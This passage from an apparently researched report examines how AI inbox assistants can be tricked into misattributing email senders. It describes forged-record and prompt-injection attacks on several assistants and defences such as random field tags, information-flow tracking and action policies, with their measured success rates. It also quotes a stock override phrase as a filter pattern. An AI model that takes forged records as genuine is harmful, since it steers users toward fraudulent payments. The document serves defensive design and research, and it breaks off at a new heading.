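Phone users respond to the caller identity on the screen, even when it is false. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten versions of a fake phone scam on 3,000 people at a university who didn't know about the study. A spoofed caller ID significantly affected whether people gave up their Social Security numbers.

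This is evidence for preventing false caller ID, since a forged number helps a criminal, but it doesn't show that people would use an A, B or C grade or an on-screen mark based on one. Someone who trusts Dana's number because it is familiar may never look at the mark beside it. In May, an FCC commissioner said that uneven use of STIR/SHAKEN undermines consumers' trust in verified calls. That judgement is plausible, given how many robocalls carry an A, but it isn't a measurement of trust.

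### Company names in the browser

The longest trial of verified names took place in web browsers. For about a decade, a company could buy an extended validation certificate. The issuer checked the company's legal identity, and browsers then displayed the company's name beside the web address, often in green. A criminal with a lookalike website could easily get an ordinary certificate, but would have found it much harder to get an extended validation certificate in the real company's name.

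The protection depended on people noticing when the name was missing. Researchers at Google tested this in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) by removing the name for some Chrome users during their normal browsing. If people had relied on the name, more of them should have hesitated or left, but most measures of behaviour didn't change. Chrome and Firefox both moved the name out of the address bar later that year.

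An older experiment found the same problem with pictures. Some banks used to show each customer a picture the customer had chosen, as a sign that the login page was genuine. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed the picture, and 23 of the 25 participants using their own bank accounts still entered their passwords. The study is small and old, but the result is so lopsided that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse it.

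These results are consistent with Hu and Wang's. The warning in that study appeared on the suspicious message, where it could interrupt the reader. The browser's company name and the bank's picture appeared when everything was fine, and the user had to remember to look for them. At Northgate, an employee would likewise have to remember to look for any badge that appears only on authenticated mail.

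### Verified logos in the inbox

BIMI, the standard that lets mail providers show a company's logo beside its authenticated messages, has the same weakness as the browser's company name. If Northgate qualified for a logo, it would appear beside Dana's real messages but not beside the criminal's message from mailhost.example. The logo would protect the employee only if they noticed the blank space or generic icon beside Dana's name on the fake message.

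Most eligible domains have no BIMI record, so the employee sees plenty of legitimate mail without a logo and has little reason to find a missing one strange. The employee might be more likely to notice a missing logo from a familiar sender, such as a bank whose logo has appeared on every message for years, but the bank picture experiment suggests that many people would overlook it there too.

Logos have some value even when readers aren't careful, because Gmail requires a certificate to display one, which makes it harder for the owner of a lookalike domain to show someone else's. But mail from a compromised account would carry the real logo, which might make a false payment request more convincing.

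### What readers do after an AI summary

People who read an assistant's summary of a message may not see a warning, logo or address unless the summary includes it. The protection these signals give then depends on how often people open the original message and how much they trust what the assistant tells them about its sender. In the attacks on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot described earlier, researchers recorded what the assistants wrote or did, not whether an unsuspecting reader believed it.

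Web search offers an indirect comparison. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

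The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short answer can settle. Email also differs from search. An employee may need to open a message to reply or find an attachment, and a request to change bank details might prompt more care than a search for a recipe. Still, the 1% figure is a reason to doubt that readers will catch false attributions by following a link to the original.

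Readers who don't check would be exposed to a familiar fraud. According to the FTC, some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. Researchers planted fake alerts of this kind in Gemini's and Copilot's summaries, in a panel that the reader already trusted.

Complaint data don't show how often AI assistants are involved in impersonation fraud. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but that category includes any complaint that mentions AI.

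## Which designs keep the sender's identity intact inside an assistant?

An assistant's maker can protect the sender's address by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, copy it from the mail record to the screen. Names inside a summary's sentences are much harder to protect. When Choi and colleagues tested defences against forged records, only one stopped every attack, and it reduced the share of useful tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With the other defences, between 22% and 50% of attacks still succeeded.

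### What connectors pass to models

Google and Microsoft both document connectors that outside developers can use. By default, neither company's connector appears to give the model an authentication result.

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the fields its Gmail connector returns for each message, including the sender, recipients, date, subject, labels such as "spam" or "important", and the body in both plain text and HTML. The list has no field for SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Google describes the sender field as an email address. If the field contains only that, the false display name in the Northgate message never reaches the model, although Dana's signature in the body still does.

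The sample response in Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* gives the display name and the address in separate fields, again with no authentication result. But a program can get a message's full headers by requesting them specifically, according to Microsoft's reference for the underlying mail interface. Those headers should include the Authentication-Results line if the receiving server wrote one. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* describes an optional setting for choosing fields, so a developer could probably request the headers through the connector too.

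These documents don't show what Gemini in Gmail or Copilot in Outlook receives, because Google and Microsoft can pass data to their own assistants in other ways.

Some assistants also use the sender to decide when to act. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail message meets a condition about its sender or subject. OpenAI doesn't specify on its help page whether a sender condition tests the display name, the address or the authenticated domain. That determines whether the criminal at mailhost.example can trigger a task that an employee set up for messages from Dana.

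### Preparing the message before the model reads it

After his August experiment with hidden text, Gibney recommended giving the model only the text the recipient would see, and keeping the headers separate from the body. He didn't test either measure.

A connector that passes on only the visible text has to work out what a mail program would display, allowing for tiny fonts, white text and other styling. Google's connector returns both versions of the body and leaves that work to the developer.

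Microsoft's mail interface has an optional field that might help with visible forged threads. It returns only the part of the body that is unique to the current message. Microsoft describes the field without explaining how the software identifies that part. If the software recognises quoted messages by their layout, it would remove the invented email from Dana along with any genuine quotations. If it compares the text with earlier messages, the invented email would stay, because no earlier message contains it.

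Keeping headers apart from the body gives limited protection. In Choi and colleagues' JSON tests, forged records still worked even though the sender and the body had separate labelled fields. The software handled the fields separately, but the model received them as one stretch of text.

Removing the punctuation that attackers imitate did work against forged records. When Choi and colleagues stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields, the attack success rate on JSON data fell to between 0% and 3.0%. But the share of correct answers with no attack also fell, from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because the same characters appear in web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content.

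A connector could also supply the receiving server's verdict in a field of its own. For the Northgate message, the record might contain:

`from_address: "billing@mailhost.example"`

`authenticated_domain: "mailhost.example"`

`display_name_unverified: "Dana Reyes (dana.reyes@northgate.example)"`

Such a field would give the model better evidence, but the model could still write "Dana", and a forged record could contain a false verdict. Choi and colleagues didn't test one.

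Ordinary code can use the verdict more reliably if it runs before the model does. *MERIDIAN* (2026) describes a small interactive project that handles emailed requests from its own website with the help of AI models. Its code accepts a message only if it has the site's exact address, the expected start to its subject line, and a recorded DKIM pass for the site's domain. The code refuses the message if any DKIM result for that domain is not a pass. The first version checked only the address, so a forged From line might have been enough to get a message accepted.

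The project's task is easy because it expects mail from one sender. Northgate could use a similar rule for a few important senders, such as its finance chief and its bank, but not for every new supplier.

### Why defences against instructions missed forged records

Choi and colleagues repeated their 108 attacks on GPT-5.2 in the simulated office, a public benchmark called AgentDojo, with eight different defences.

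| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for planted instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| Output checker | Uses AI to compare the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | Has the agent plan its steps before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable ending to field names | 28.7% |
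| Isolated reader | Has a model without tools read the untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Normal data tracking | Adds labels and rules to the isolated reader | 23.1% |
| Action policies | Limits which tools the agent may use, and how | 22.2% |
| Strict data tracking | Also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data | 0% |

One attack is worth about 0.9 percentage points, so the input filter was no better or worse than having no added defence.

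GPT-5.2 is trained to resist planted instructions by distinguishing its instructions from the data it reads. A forged record is data that imitates other data, so a model can make this distinction correctly and still name the wrong sender. Choi and colleagues suggest also training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, but they didn't try this.

The input filter failed for a similar reason. It was designed to detect text such as "ignore previous instructions", and it caught 326 of the benchmark's 935 instruction attacks but none of the forged records, which contain no such text. Google requires developers who use its Workspace connectors to screen prompts and responses for malicious content with its own product, Model Armor, or another tool. Choi and colleagues tested a filter from Meta, so their result doesn't show how well Model Armor would work. But a developer who meets Google's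 requirement can't assume that the filter protects sender names.

The output checker looked for actions that didn't fit the user's request. If an employee asks who sent an email and the agent answers "Dana", the answer fits the request even if Dana's name was forged. The checker allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human reviewer. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases, and the reasons it gave in the other 13 could have misled the reviewer.

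### Random tags on field names

A random tag keeps an attacker from predicting the format of a record. Each time the connector fetches messages, software could rename the "sender" field to something like "sender_f7x9k2" and tell the model to trust only fields with that ending. The attacker has to write the email before the software generates the tag, so they can only guess it. If the six characters are lower-case letters and digits, there are $36^6$ possible tags, or about 2.2 billion.

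In Choi and colleagues' tests of single questions about JSON data, random tags reduced the attack's success rate from 31.3–43.3% to 0–3.0%. The attack did no better when it had the correct tag, so the tag's secrecy can't explain the whole improvement. The added instruction to the model may have contributed. Secrecy mattered much more on simulated web pages, where random codes replaced the numbers that identify buttons. Attacks there succeeded 60% to 100% of the time with the right code and never with the wrong one.

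Some evidence also comes from a real product, OpenAI's web browser ChatGPT Atlas. It already used random codes to identify the parts of a page, and Choi and colleagues' attack on it failed. Similar attacks worked on three other web agents, which used predictable numbers.

Random tags slightly reduced the agent's performance in the AgentDojo test, where it completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks with them and 86.5% without them, a difference of about three tasks out of 96. On the single questions, the share of correct answers changed by less than a percentage point for the OpenAI and Google models but fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

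The attacks that still worked in AgentDojo added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, if a user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent might include an invented one even though its fields had no valid tag. Random tags worked better when the agent had to read one particular field, such as the sender of a given email.

This weakness matters for an inbox assistant because "What do I need to do today?" requires the model to collect items from the whole inbox, whereas "Who sent this message?" depends on a single field. A forged request from Dana could survive in the to-do list much as the false transaction did. Choi and colleagues didn't report results for to-do lists, so the 28.7% rate may be too high or too low for this use.

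Tags also have to attach to field names, so a developer whose connector sends plain text, as the Slack connector in Choi and colleagues' test did, would first have to change the format.

### Tracking where text came from

Another approach records the origin of text outside the text, where an attacker can't edit it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. When a tool returns an email, software labels each field as trusted or untrusted. Anything a model produces from several pieces of data gets the least trusted label among them. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, such as sending a message, the software checks the labels against a policy and can block the action.

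The model may mistake part of the criminal's email for a message from Dana, but a forged record can't change its label, so the software still treats all of it as untrusted body text.

Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a sender's address as trusted when mail servers authenticate it under DMARC. In their experiments, they instead labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it.

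Labels can also list possible authors. Let $W(m)$ be the set of people who could have written message $m$. For a summary of $n$ messages, Costa and colleagues' rule gives

$$W(\text{summary}) = W(m_1) \cup W(m_2) \cup \dots \cup W(m_n)$$

If a summary draws on messages from 12 people, listing all 12 as possible sources is accurate, but it doesn't tell the employee whose message the sentence about bank details came from. Software could shorten the list by summarising each message separately.

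#### What tracking leaves unprotected

With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real. They didn't count attacks that changed only text, without altering the agent's course of action or leaking confidential data. Their policies apply to tool calls and treat the agent's answer to the user as having no consequences. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still write a false summary if one of the emails contained an instruction to do so. For an inbox assistant, the answer is the main product, and a wrong name in it alone can cause a wrong payment.

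Choi and colleagues stopped all 108 attacks with a strict version of CaMeL, a research system that works on similar principles. Their result is more relevant to attribution because they extended the policies to cover the final answer. In its simplest form, CaMeL has a model without tools read untrusted text and pass on the values that another model needs. Forged records still succeeded in 25.0% of cases against this version because they misled the model that read them. The strict version also labels those values and tracks indirect effects.

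The normal version of CaMeL should have stopped more than it did, because its rate of 23.1% was partly due to a bug that removed labels when the isolated model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported the bug but gave no results for a corrected version, which might balance security and usefulness better than either version they tested.

Software can also lose track of where data came from when it converts that data into text. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) notes that an earlier tracking system didn't consider attacks that use images and other media, and proposes attaching labels during conversion. For example, if the criminal attached a picture of a fake email from Dana, any text extracted from the picture would need the same label as the criminal's message.

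#### The cost in useful work

Strict tracking can block the tasks people want an assistant to do. Email summaries consist mostly of untrusted text, so a policy that is very cautious about such text will interfere with ordinary summaries. Costa and colleagues found a similar problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an unprotected agent completed 98.8% of them, compared with 52.5% for FIDES with its policies on. Many of the blocked tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much as an employee does when paying a supplier's invoice.

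The comparison may be unfair to tracking, however. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real agents often ask for approval before they act. They therefore measure

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ human approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Earlier studies measured how often agents with tracking completed tasks without human help (TCR@0). They compared this with the completion rate of unprotected agents, which could take any number of actions that ought to need approval. The drop to 36.5% in Choi and colleagues' test may be misleading in the same way, since a user could approve some of the blocked actions.

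Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and it cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. One of its methods is to ask the user to endorse a whole message, so an email containing ten tasks requires one decision instead of ten.

If the Northgate employee endorses the criminal's email because the assistant says it came from Dana, the software will treat everything in the email as trusted. The request for endorsement should therefore show the address from the mail record, as any approval dialog should.

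#### Restricting actions without identifying the author

Software can sometimes check where the details of an action came from instead of establishing who wrote a message. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to forward a colleague's project notes to another colleague. An email under the first colleague's name asks the agent to send the whole thread to an outside address instead. Agent-Sentry's review treats this as suspicious because the new address came from the email and not from the user, whether or not the colleague wrote the email.

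The same principle would help at Northgate. If new bank details come only from an email, the software could require confirmation from another source, even when the email really is from Dana. This would also protect the company if a criminal had taken over her mailbox.

Action policies of this kind interfered relatively little with the agent's work in Choi and colleagues' test, where it completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks. However, 22.2% of attacks succeeded, mostly because rules that cover every dangerous detail are hard to write. The policies offer little protection to a user who only reads a summary, because the assistant takes no action for the software to block.

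### Letting ordinary code print the sender

An assistant's software can print the sender above each item without asking the model for it. The model returns a summary and the ID of the message it came from. The software then looks up that message and displays its address and authenticated domain:

> **From:** billing@mailhost.example (authenticated domain: mailhost.example)
> Update a supplier's bank details before Friday's payment run.

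The model doesn't write the top line, so no text in the email can make the model change it. This should stop both the original Dana Reyes message and a forged record from putting Dana's address at the top, if the software prints the right record.

The model might still choose the wrong ID. Choi and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem on a simulated shopping site by posting a product review with a fake "Read More" button that had the ID of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to open the rest of the review, its software clicked "Buy Now". If an email connector numbered messages 1, 2 and 3, a criminal could put the number of one of Dana's real messages in a forged record. The software might then print Dana's real address above the criminal's request.

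Long random IDs would make this much harder. A safer method is to give the model one message at a time and print that message's sender above the model's output. The model then has no ID to choose, but it also can't combine several messages into one answer. An assistant could still combine the outputs in a second step, but it might mix up the sources again.

Veit and colleagues warn that mail programs can't rely on DMARC protection being in place. If Northgate's server delivers a message that forges Dana's real address, software that prints only the From address will repeat the forgery. The software also needs to show the authentication result, and to omit the display name or clearly mark it as unverified.

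Existing products offer something close to this. According to *Gmail*, Anthropic's help page for its Gmail connector, Claude's answers cite the emails it used and link to the originals where possible. A user can check the sender by following the link. A printed line would show the sender to people who don't click, who were the vast majority in Pew's study of AI summaries in web search. A voice assistant would have to read the line aloud.

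Even a correct line doesn't control what the model writes below it. With the forged thread in which Dana approves the new account, the employee might see this:

> **From:** billing@mailhost.example (authenticated domain: mailhost.example)
> Dana Reyes approved the supplier's new account on Tuesday. The supplier is asking when you will pay.

The top line is accurate, but the first sentence attributes an invented approval to Dana. A careful employee might wonder why her approval came from an outside address. Others may assume the supplier forwarded her email, as honest suppliers often do.

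Software could look for this kind of sentence by comparing the people named in a summary with the senders of the original messages. If the summary reports that Dana approved something and none of those messages came from her address, the software could add a warning. It would also flag many legitimate forwarded messages and meeting minutes, so employees might learn to ignore the warnings. The model could avoid the false attribution by writing "The email includes a message that appears to be from Dana", which is true whether the quotation is genuine or forged. But it would first have to recognise the text as a quotation, and a forged record can make it treat the text as a separate email from Dana.

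## What should an assistant promise users about who wrote what?

An assistant's maker can safely promise to show the address and authenticated domain that the mail system recorded for each message, because ordinary code can copy both to the screen. Promising that every name in a summary is right would be much riskier. No maker can promise that Dana Reyes wrote a message, because the email alone can't establish that.

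An assistant's maker could offer users one of five guarantees, from weakest to strongest: a general disclaimer, the recorded address, the authenticated domain, a match with a known correspondent, or confirmation from the person through a second channel. This list is a proposal, not an industry scheme. The table shows what the Northgate employee would learn from the last four. Its entries are inferences from the attacks described earlier, not test results.

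| Attack | Recorded address | Authenticated domain | Known correspondent | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False display name (the Dana Reyes message) or forged record | billing@mailhost.example | mailhost.example | New address for Dana | Dana denies it |
| Forgery of Dana's real address | Dana's address | Unverified | No match, because the domain check failed | Dana denies it |
| Lookalike domain | The lookalike address | The lookalike domain, as authenticated | New address for Dana | Dana denies it |
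| Takeover of Dana's mailbox, or replay of her old email | Dana's address | northgate.example | Match | Dana denies it |

### Today's disclaimers

The disclaimer isn't in the table because it is the same for every message. It is also most of what makers offer now, even where they advertise attribution as a reason to use the product. The first sample question in Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) is about which performance improvements a colleague called Owen "mentioned". Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* suggests asking for outstanding invoices from vendors, and says the feature "eliminates the need to review individual messages". But the feature isn't available when a user limits a search to one sender with Gmail's `from:` operator, so an answer about Owen depends on which emails the software picks and how the model interprets them.

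Google is more cautious in *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*, its help page for thread summaries. It warns that Gemini features may suggest inaccurate information, tells users not to rely on them for financial advice, and says the suggestions "should not be attributed to Google". The page contains no promise about senders. An employee who skips the individual messages can't check the summary against them.

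Microsoft (2025) gives no warranty in its terms for consumer Copilot, and makes users solely responsible for actions Copilot takes at their request. In a passage on other people's privacy, it tells users not to use Copilot to try to verify someone's identity. The terms also describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft has since agreed this wording needs an update. The terms don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app says so, so they probably don't cover the assistant in a company's Outlook.

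The summary of the Dana Reyes message would carry the same disclaimer, that it may contain mistakes, as the summary of every honest message that day. The assistant's maker can add this disclaimer without expense or anyone's cooperation, but the employee must then either recheck everything or accept the risk.

### Who is liable for a wrong name?

A disclaimer may not determine who pays for an assistant's mistake. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* recounts a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website,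 whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The article's main story is closer to the Northgate case. The writer's partner received an email warning that her Android device had malware, so the writer searched Google for the sender's address. Google's AI Overview described it as "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google related to Android devices". Google's press office quickly confirmed that this was wrong. Small print under the answer warned of possible mistakes. Google told Consumer NZ that the vast majority of its AI Overviews are helpful and that people can follow the links to learn more.

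Consumer NZ, a consumer advocacy group, believes Google should be responsible for such answers. But it writes that Google would not have been liable for a loss, which would have fallen on the victim or their bank. It wants New Zealand to give banks, phone companies and digital platforms specific duties to act against scams, and to make them liable if they fail.

Neither case shows what would happen to Northgate. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own fares to one of its customers, whereas an inbox assistant describes someone else's message, so its maker could argue that the criminal made the false statement. Northgate is also a business, so its contract with the maker might matter more than consumer law.

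A specific guarantee would probably make a user's claim against the maker easier to argue. If a maker promises that the sender line always shows the address in the mail record, and the line shows another address, the employee can point to the broken promise. This gives users a reason to want guarantees and helps explain why makers prefer disclaimers. A maker that fears liability can still make a narrow promise that it can enforce in code.

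### The recorded address

The narrowest promise of this kind is that software, not the model, will print the From address beside each item. The assistant's maker and the connector's developer can keep this promise without help from senders. The employee would see billing@mailhost.example beside the Dana Reyes message.

The drawback of identifying senders by address is mostly inconvenience. People think in names, and many legitimate addresses are long or belong to outside services that a company uses for invoices. The assistant can still include the name by printing `billing@mailhost.example, using the name "Dana Reyes"`, which keeps the useful part of the display name and shows that the sender chose it. If the display name contains an email address, the software should leave that address out, because a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the real one.

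This guarantee works only if the reader knows which addresses to expect. An employee who has never heard of mailhost.example might assume it belongs to Northgate's new invoicing tool. The guarantee also does not protect against a forgery of Dana's real address.

### The authenticated domain, or "unverified"

The next promise is to show the domain that the receiving server authenticated, or "unverified" if there isn't one. This takes more cooperation, because the owner of the sending domain has to set up authentication, the receiving server has to record the result, and the connector has to pass it on. "Unverified" should mean only that the server didn't confirm the domain. The reason could be a failed check, a missing DMARC record or a temporary error, and the user should be able to open the details to see which.

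A maker might be tempted to put a warning on every unverified message. Suppose that 1,000 honest messages arrive, that 50 of them fail the checks, and that one forgery arrives and fails too. The software shows 51 warnings, and the share that are false is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 1} \approx 98\%$$

Over two working weeks, an employee who gets 100 messages a day would see about five false warnings a day and only one real warning in total. Half of the warnings would be real only if just one of the 1,000 honest messages failed. If the fraud were the Dana Reyes message, which passes, all 50 warnings would be false and the fraud would arrive without a warning.

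People would probably learn to ignore warnings that are almost always false, so "Unverified" should be plain text in the same place and style as a domain name, with no red triangle. The software can reserve warnings for contradictions, such as a display name that matches a colleague's on a message from an address the colleague has never used. If that rule caught the forgery and flagged only two of the 1,000 honest messages (an invented figure), one warning in three would be correct.

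Plain wording also matters to honest senders who can't or don't authenticate. A small supplier shouldn't look fraudulent just because it has no DMARC record.

Anonymous senders need a little more protection. Suppose someone at Northgate opens an account at mailhost.example to report that Dana is taking bribes. A domain check doesn't require the sender's name, so the assistant can accurately report that the message was authenticated as coming from mailhost.example and that there is no earlier correspondence with the sender. But the assistant would harm these senders if it left their messages out of its summaries or put them at the bottom. Its maker could promise not to hide a message solely because the sender is unverified or new, though spam filters would still remove some of these messages for other reasons.

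An assistant can also make users too confident. If the criminal owns northgate-finance.example and has set up authentication, a green "Verified" badge would help the fraud. The badge doesn't show what was verified, and readers will tend to assume that the message is really from Dana. "Domain: northgate-finance.example" is a narrower claim and gives the employee a chance to notice the wrong name. The employee may still miss it, since people in earlier experiments often overlooked security signs in a browser or on a bank's login page.

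### A match with a known correspondent

Software can deal with lookalikes better by comparing each message with the user's past mail. Let $K$ be the set of addresses that the employee or Northgate has confirmed as Dana's. For a message with From address $a$, the rule would be

$$\text{show "Dana Reyes"} \iff a \in K \ \text{ and DMARC passes for the domain of } a$$

For the original message, the employee might see this:

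> **New address:** billing@mailhost.example is using the name "Dana Reyes". Dana's earlier messages came from dana.reyes@northgate.example.

With this wording, the employee learns of the contradiction directly. If they saw only the authenticated domain, they would have to notice for themselves that something was missing. The wording works equally well against a lookalike domain, because the employee has no history with northgate-finance.example, however convincing it looks.

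Deciding what goes into $K$ is the difficult part. If software saves every name and address it sees together, the criminal can send a harmless note as "Dana Reyes" from mailhost.example, then send the payment request a week later, when the address is already saved. Saving an address once the user has replied to it is only slightly safer, since the criminal needs just one reply.

Google's signals for picking out important contacts in Gmail may be good enough for sorting an inbox, where a mistake does little harm. The maker should not base an identity guarantee on anything inferred from message content, because a stranger can write "as your finance chief" in an email. The company directory is a better source for colleagues. Northgate could use supplier addresses that somebody has already checked by phone.

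This guarantee depends on the same domain owners and mail servers as the previous one, and it also needs access to the user's mail history or a directory. That access reduces privacy somewhat, though an inbox assistant usually has it already. For mail from a small supplier without authentication, the assistant could show an intermediate message, such as "Same address as before, but unverified."

Comparing a message with earlier ones doesn't help when the correspondent is new. A supplier's bank details often first appear in its first invoice, when there is no history to compare. Known correspondents can also appear under new addresses because they change jobs, write from personal accounts or post to mailing lists that replace their address. The assistant should describe these addresses as new and leave it to the user to confirm them.

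A match also doesn't show who typed the message, so "Dana's usual address" would be a more accurate label than "Dana".

### Confirmation through a second channel

To confirm that Dana stands behind a request, someone has to ask her through a channel the email's sender doesn't control. Sadek and Kuznetsov quote their company's security chief, Guy Stern, who advises "always verifying high-stakes requests through a separate, trusted channel". Sean Lyons of Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, gives similar advice in the Consumer NZ article.

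The employee has to choose the channel without relying on the message. A phone number in the signature can't be trusted, because the criminal may have written it. An incoming call that shows Dana's number isn't enough either, because even the highest attestation level covers only the number, not the speaker. The employee should call the number in the company directory. An assistant can look it up there, but it must not search the inbox for Dana's number, because it might find the criminal's.

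The wording of the confirmation also matters, because if Dana has sent several emails that day, she could honestly answer yes to "Did you email me?" while thinking of the wrong one. An approval screen in the payment system could instead show her the supplier's name, the new account number and the amount, and let her approve or reject the change. She would then be confirming the change itself, which matters more to Northgate than who typed the email. The assistant could report "Dana Reyes approved this change in the payment system at 10:42", taking the name and time from that system's record.

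Confirmation by Dana would survive every attack in the table, but it wouldn't make the payment safe if a criminal had fooled Dana first. Someone who controls the supplier's mailbox could send her the new account details, and she might pass them on in good faith. For a change of bank details, it would be better to call the supplier on a number Northgate already had.

This guarantee is the only one of the five that requires another person's time for each request. At five minutes per call, confirming 100 messages a day would take more than eight hours, so it makes sense almost only for payments, passwords and confidential files. There, the maker could promise that the assistant will not act until the confirmation arrives, and will never show a person as "confirmed" because of something in an email.

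### Quoted words belong to the message that carried them

None of the sender guarantees covers the forged thread, in which an email from mailhost.example contains an invented approval from Dana. A maker would need to add a separate promise that the assistant attributes quoted or forwarded words to the message that carried them. Under that rule, the summary would read:

> A message from billing@mailhost.example includes text presented as Dana Reyes's approval of a new account. This mailbox has no matching message from Dana.

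The second sentence comes from a search of the employee's mail. If the search finds Dana's original and it passed authentication as northgate.example, the assistant can link to it and attribute the words to her address. If the search finds nothing, that proves little, because Dana may have written to someone else, but the assistant should still report the result and leave the quotation attributed to the outside sender.

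The same rule helps when nobody is lying. If Dana forwards a supplier's request and asks "Is this genuine?", the assistant should write that Dana forwarded the request and questioned it. In a chain of forwards, the receiving server checked only the sender of the outermost message, so every name further in is reported by that sender.

Outlook already has part of what this would need. Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook* says that a summary may include numbered citations that open the cited email. Copilot could use these citations to show which email a sentence came from. But Microsoft doesn't say that every summary will have them, and its instructions for phones don't mention them. A citation also doesn't correct the sentence it follows. If a criminal posing as Dana sent email 2, "Dana approved the account [2]" is still false.

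Software can avoid most of the tedium this wording could add to summaries, especially in long threads where every reply repeats the earlier messages, by matching each quotation against mail it already has. If a quotation faithfully copies a message in the mailbox, the assistant can summarise the original. Only quotations with no match, or with changes, need the extra words. When a user asks what Owen mentioned and the only evidence is someone else's account, "Priya reports that Owen suggested a larger cache" is hardly longer than "Owen suggested a larger cache".

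This promise is still harder to keep than a promise about the sender line. Ordinary code can supply the citation, but the model phrases the sentence, and the maker can only measure how often it does so correctly.

### Keeping the assistant's own voice separate

Users also need to know when the assistant or its maker is speaking to them. Apple took a step toward this after the BBC complaint about false news summaries. In test versions of iOS 26, Apple put the summaries in italics with a "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" note, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. 9to5Mac reported that the released version had the note on news summaries and showed a red warning about possible errors when a user first turned the feature on.

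Apple's label helps readers see that the BBC didn't write the summary. It doesn't address the reverse problem, in which a stranger's words look like the assistant's. A fake security alert in a Gmail summary would carry an accurate "summarised by AI" label and could still pass for a notice from Google. Google says that Gemini in Workspace warns users when content has security risks, and sometimes leaves the malicious part out of its answer. A user who has seen a real warning has good reason to believe a fake one in the same panel.

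The maker could promise that its own warnings will appear only in a fixed area outside the summary, and that ordinary code will write them, so nothing in an email could put text there. The software could also remove phone numbers and links from anything in the summary panel that resembles an account alert, and put the heading "From messages you received" on the panel. A voice assistant could use a different voice or a short sound for its own notices.

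Keeping this promise needs no cooperation from senders, but it takes up some screen space and limits the design somewhat. It wouldn't stop the model from repeating "Your account is at risk", and a user who hasn't learned the layout might believe it. Removing the phone number and link therefore matters as much as the boundary, because the victim then has nothing to call or click.

### What 300 clean tests can support

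A promise about the wording of summaries depends on the model, so the maker needs to know how often it fails. Suppose the maker tests 300 independent messages and finds no wrong attribution. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

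So the maker could state with 95% confidence that the error rate on such mail is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages tested. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the maker would need about 3,000 messages without an error.

Even 1% isn't very reassuring, because the employee who gets 100 messages a day could still see up to ten wrong names in two working weeks.

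The tests also have to be independent. If the maker builds 30 emails and runs each ten times, the repeats may add as little as Gibney's did, and with 30 effective tests the upper bound is about 10%. The messages also have to resemble the mail that customers get, including forwards, shared mailboxes and badly formatted invoices. A perfect score on tidy two-person threads would support a promise only about threads of that kind.

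No sample of this kind supports a promise about attackers, because they look for messages that work instead of choosing them at random. In tests by Choi and colleagues, some defences that stopped almost every planted instruction let many forged records through. A maker that had tested only planted instructions could have advertised an error rate below 1% in good faith, but the claim would not have held against an attacker who used the newer method of forging records.

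Attackers can also simply try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A maker should separate promises about how its software works from promises about how often its model makes mistakes. "Our code prints the sender line, and the model can't change it" is a claim about the software, which outside experts can inspect and attack. "Our summaries name the wrong person less than 1% of the time" should come with the test date, the model version, the kind of mail tested, and a statement that the figure covers mistakes and not attacks. The maker would have to repeat the test after every significant change to the model.

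### When an assistant writes or sends the mail

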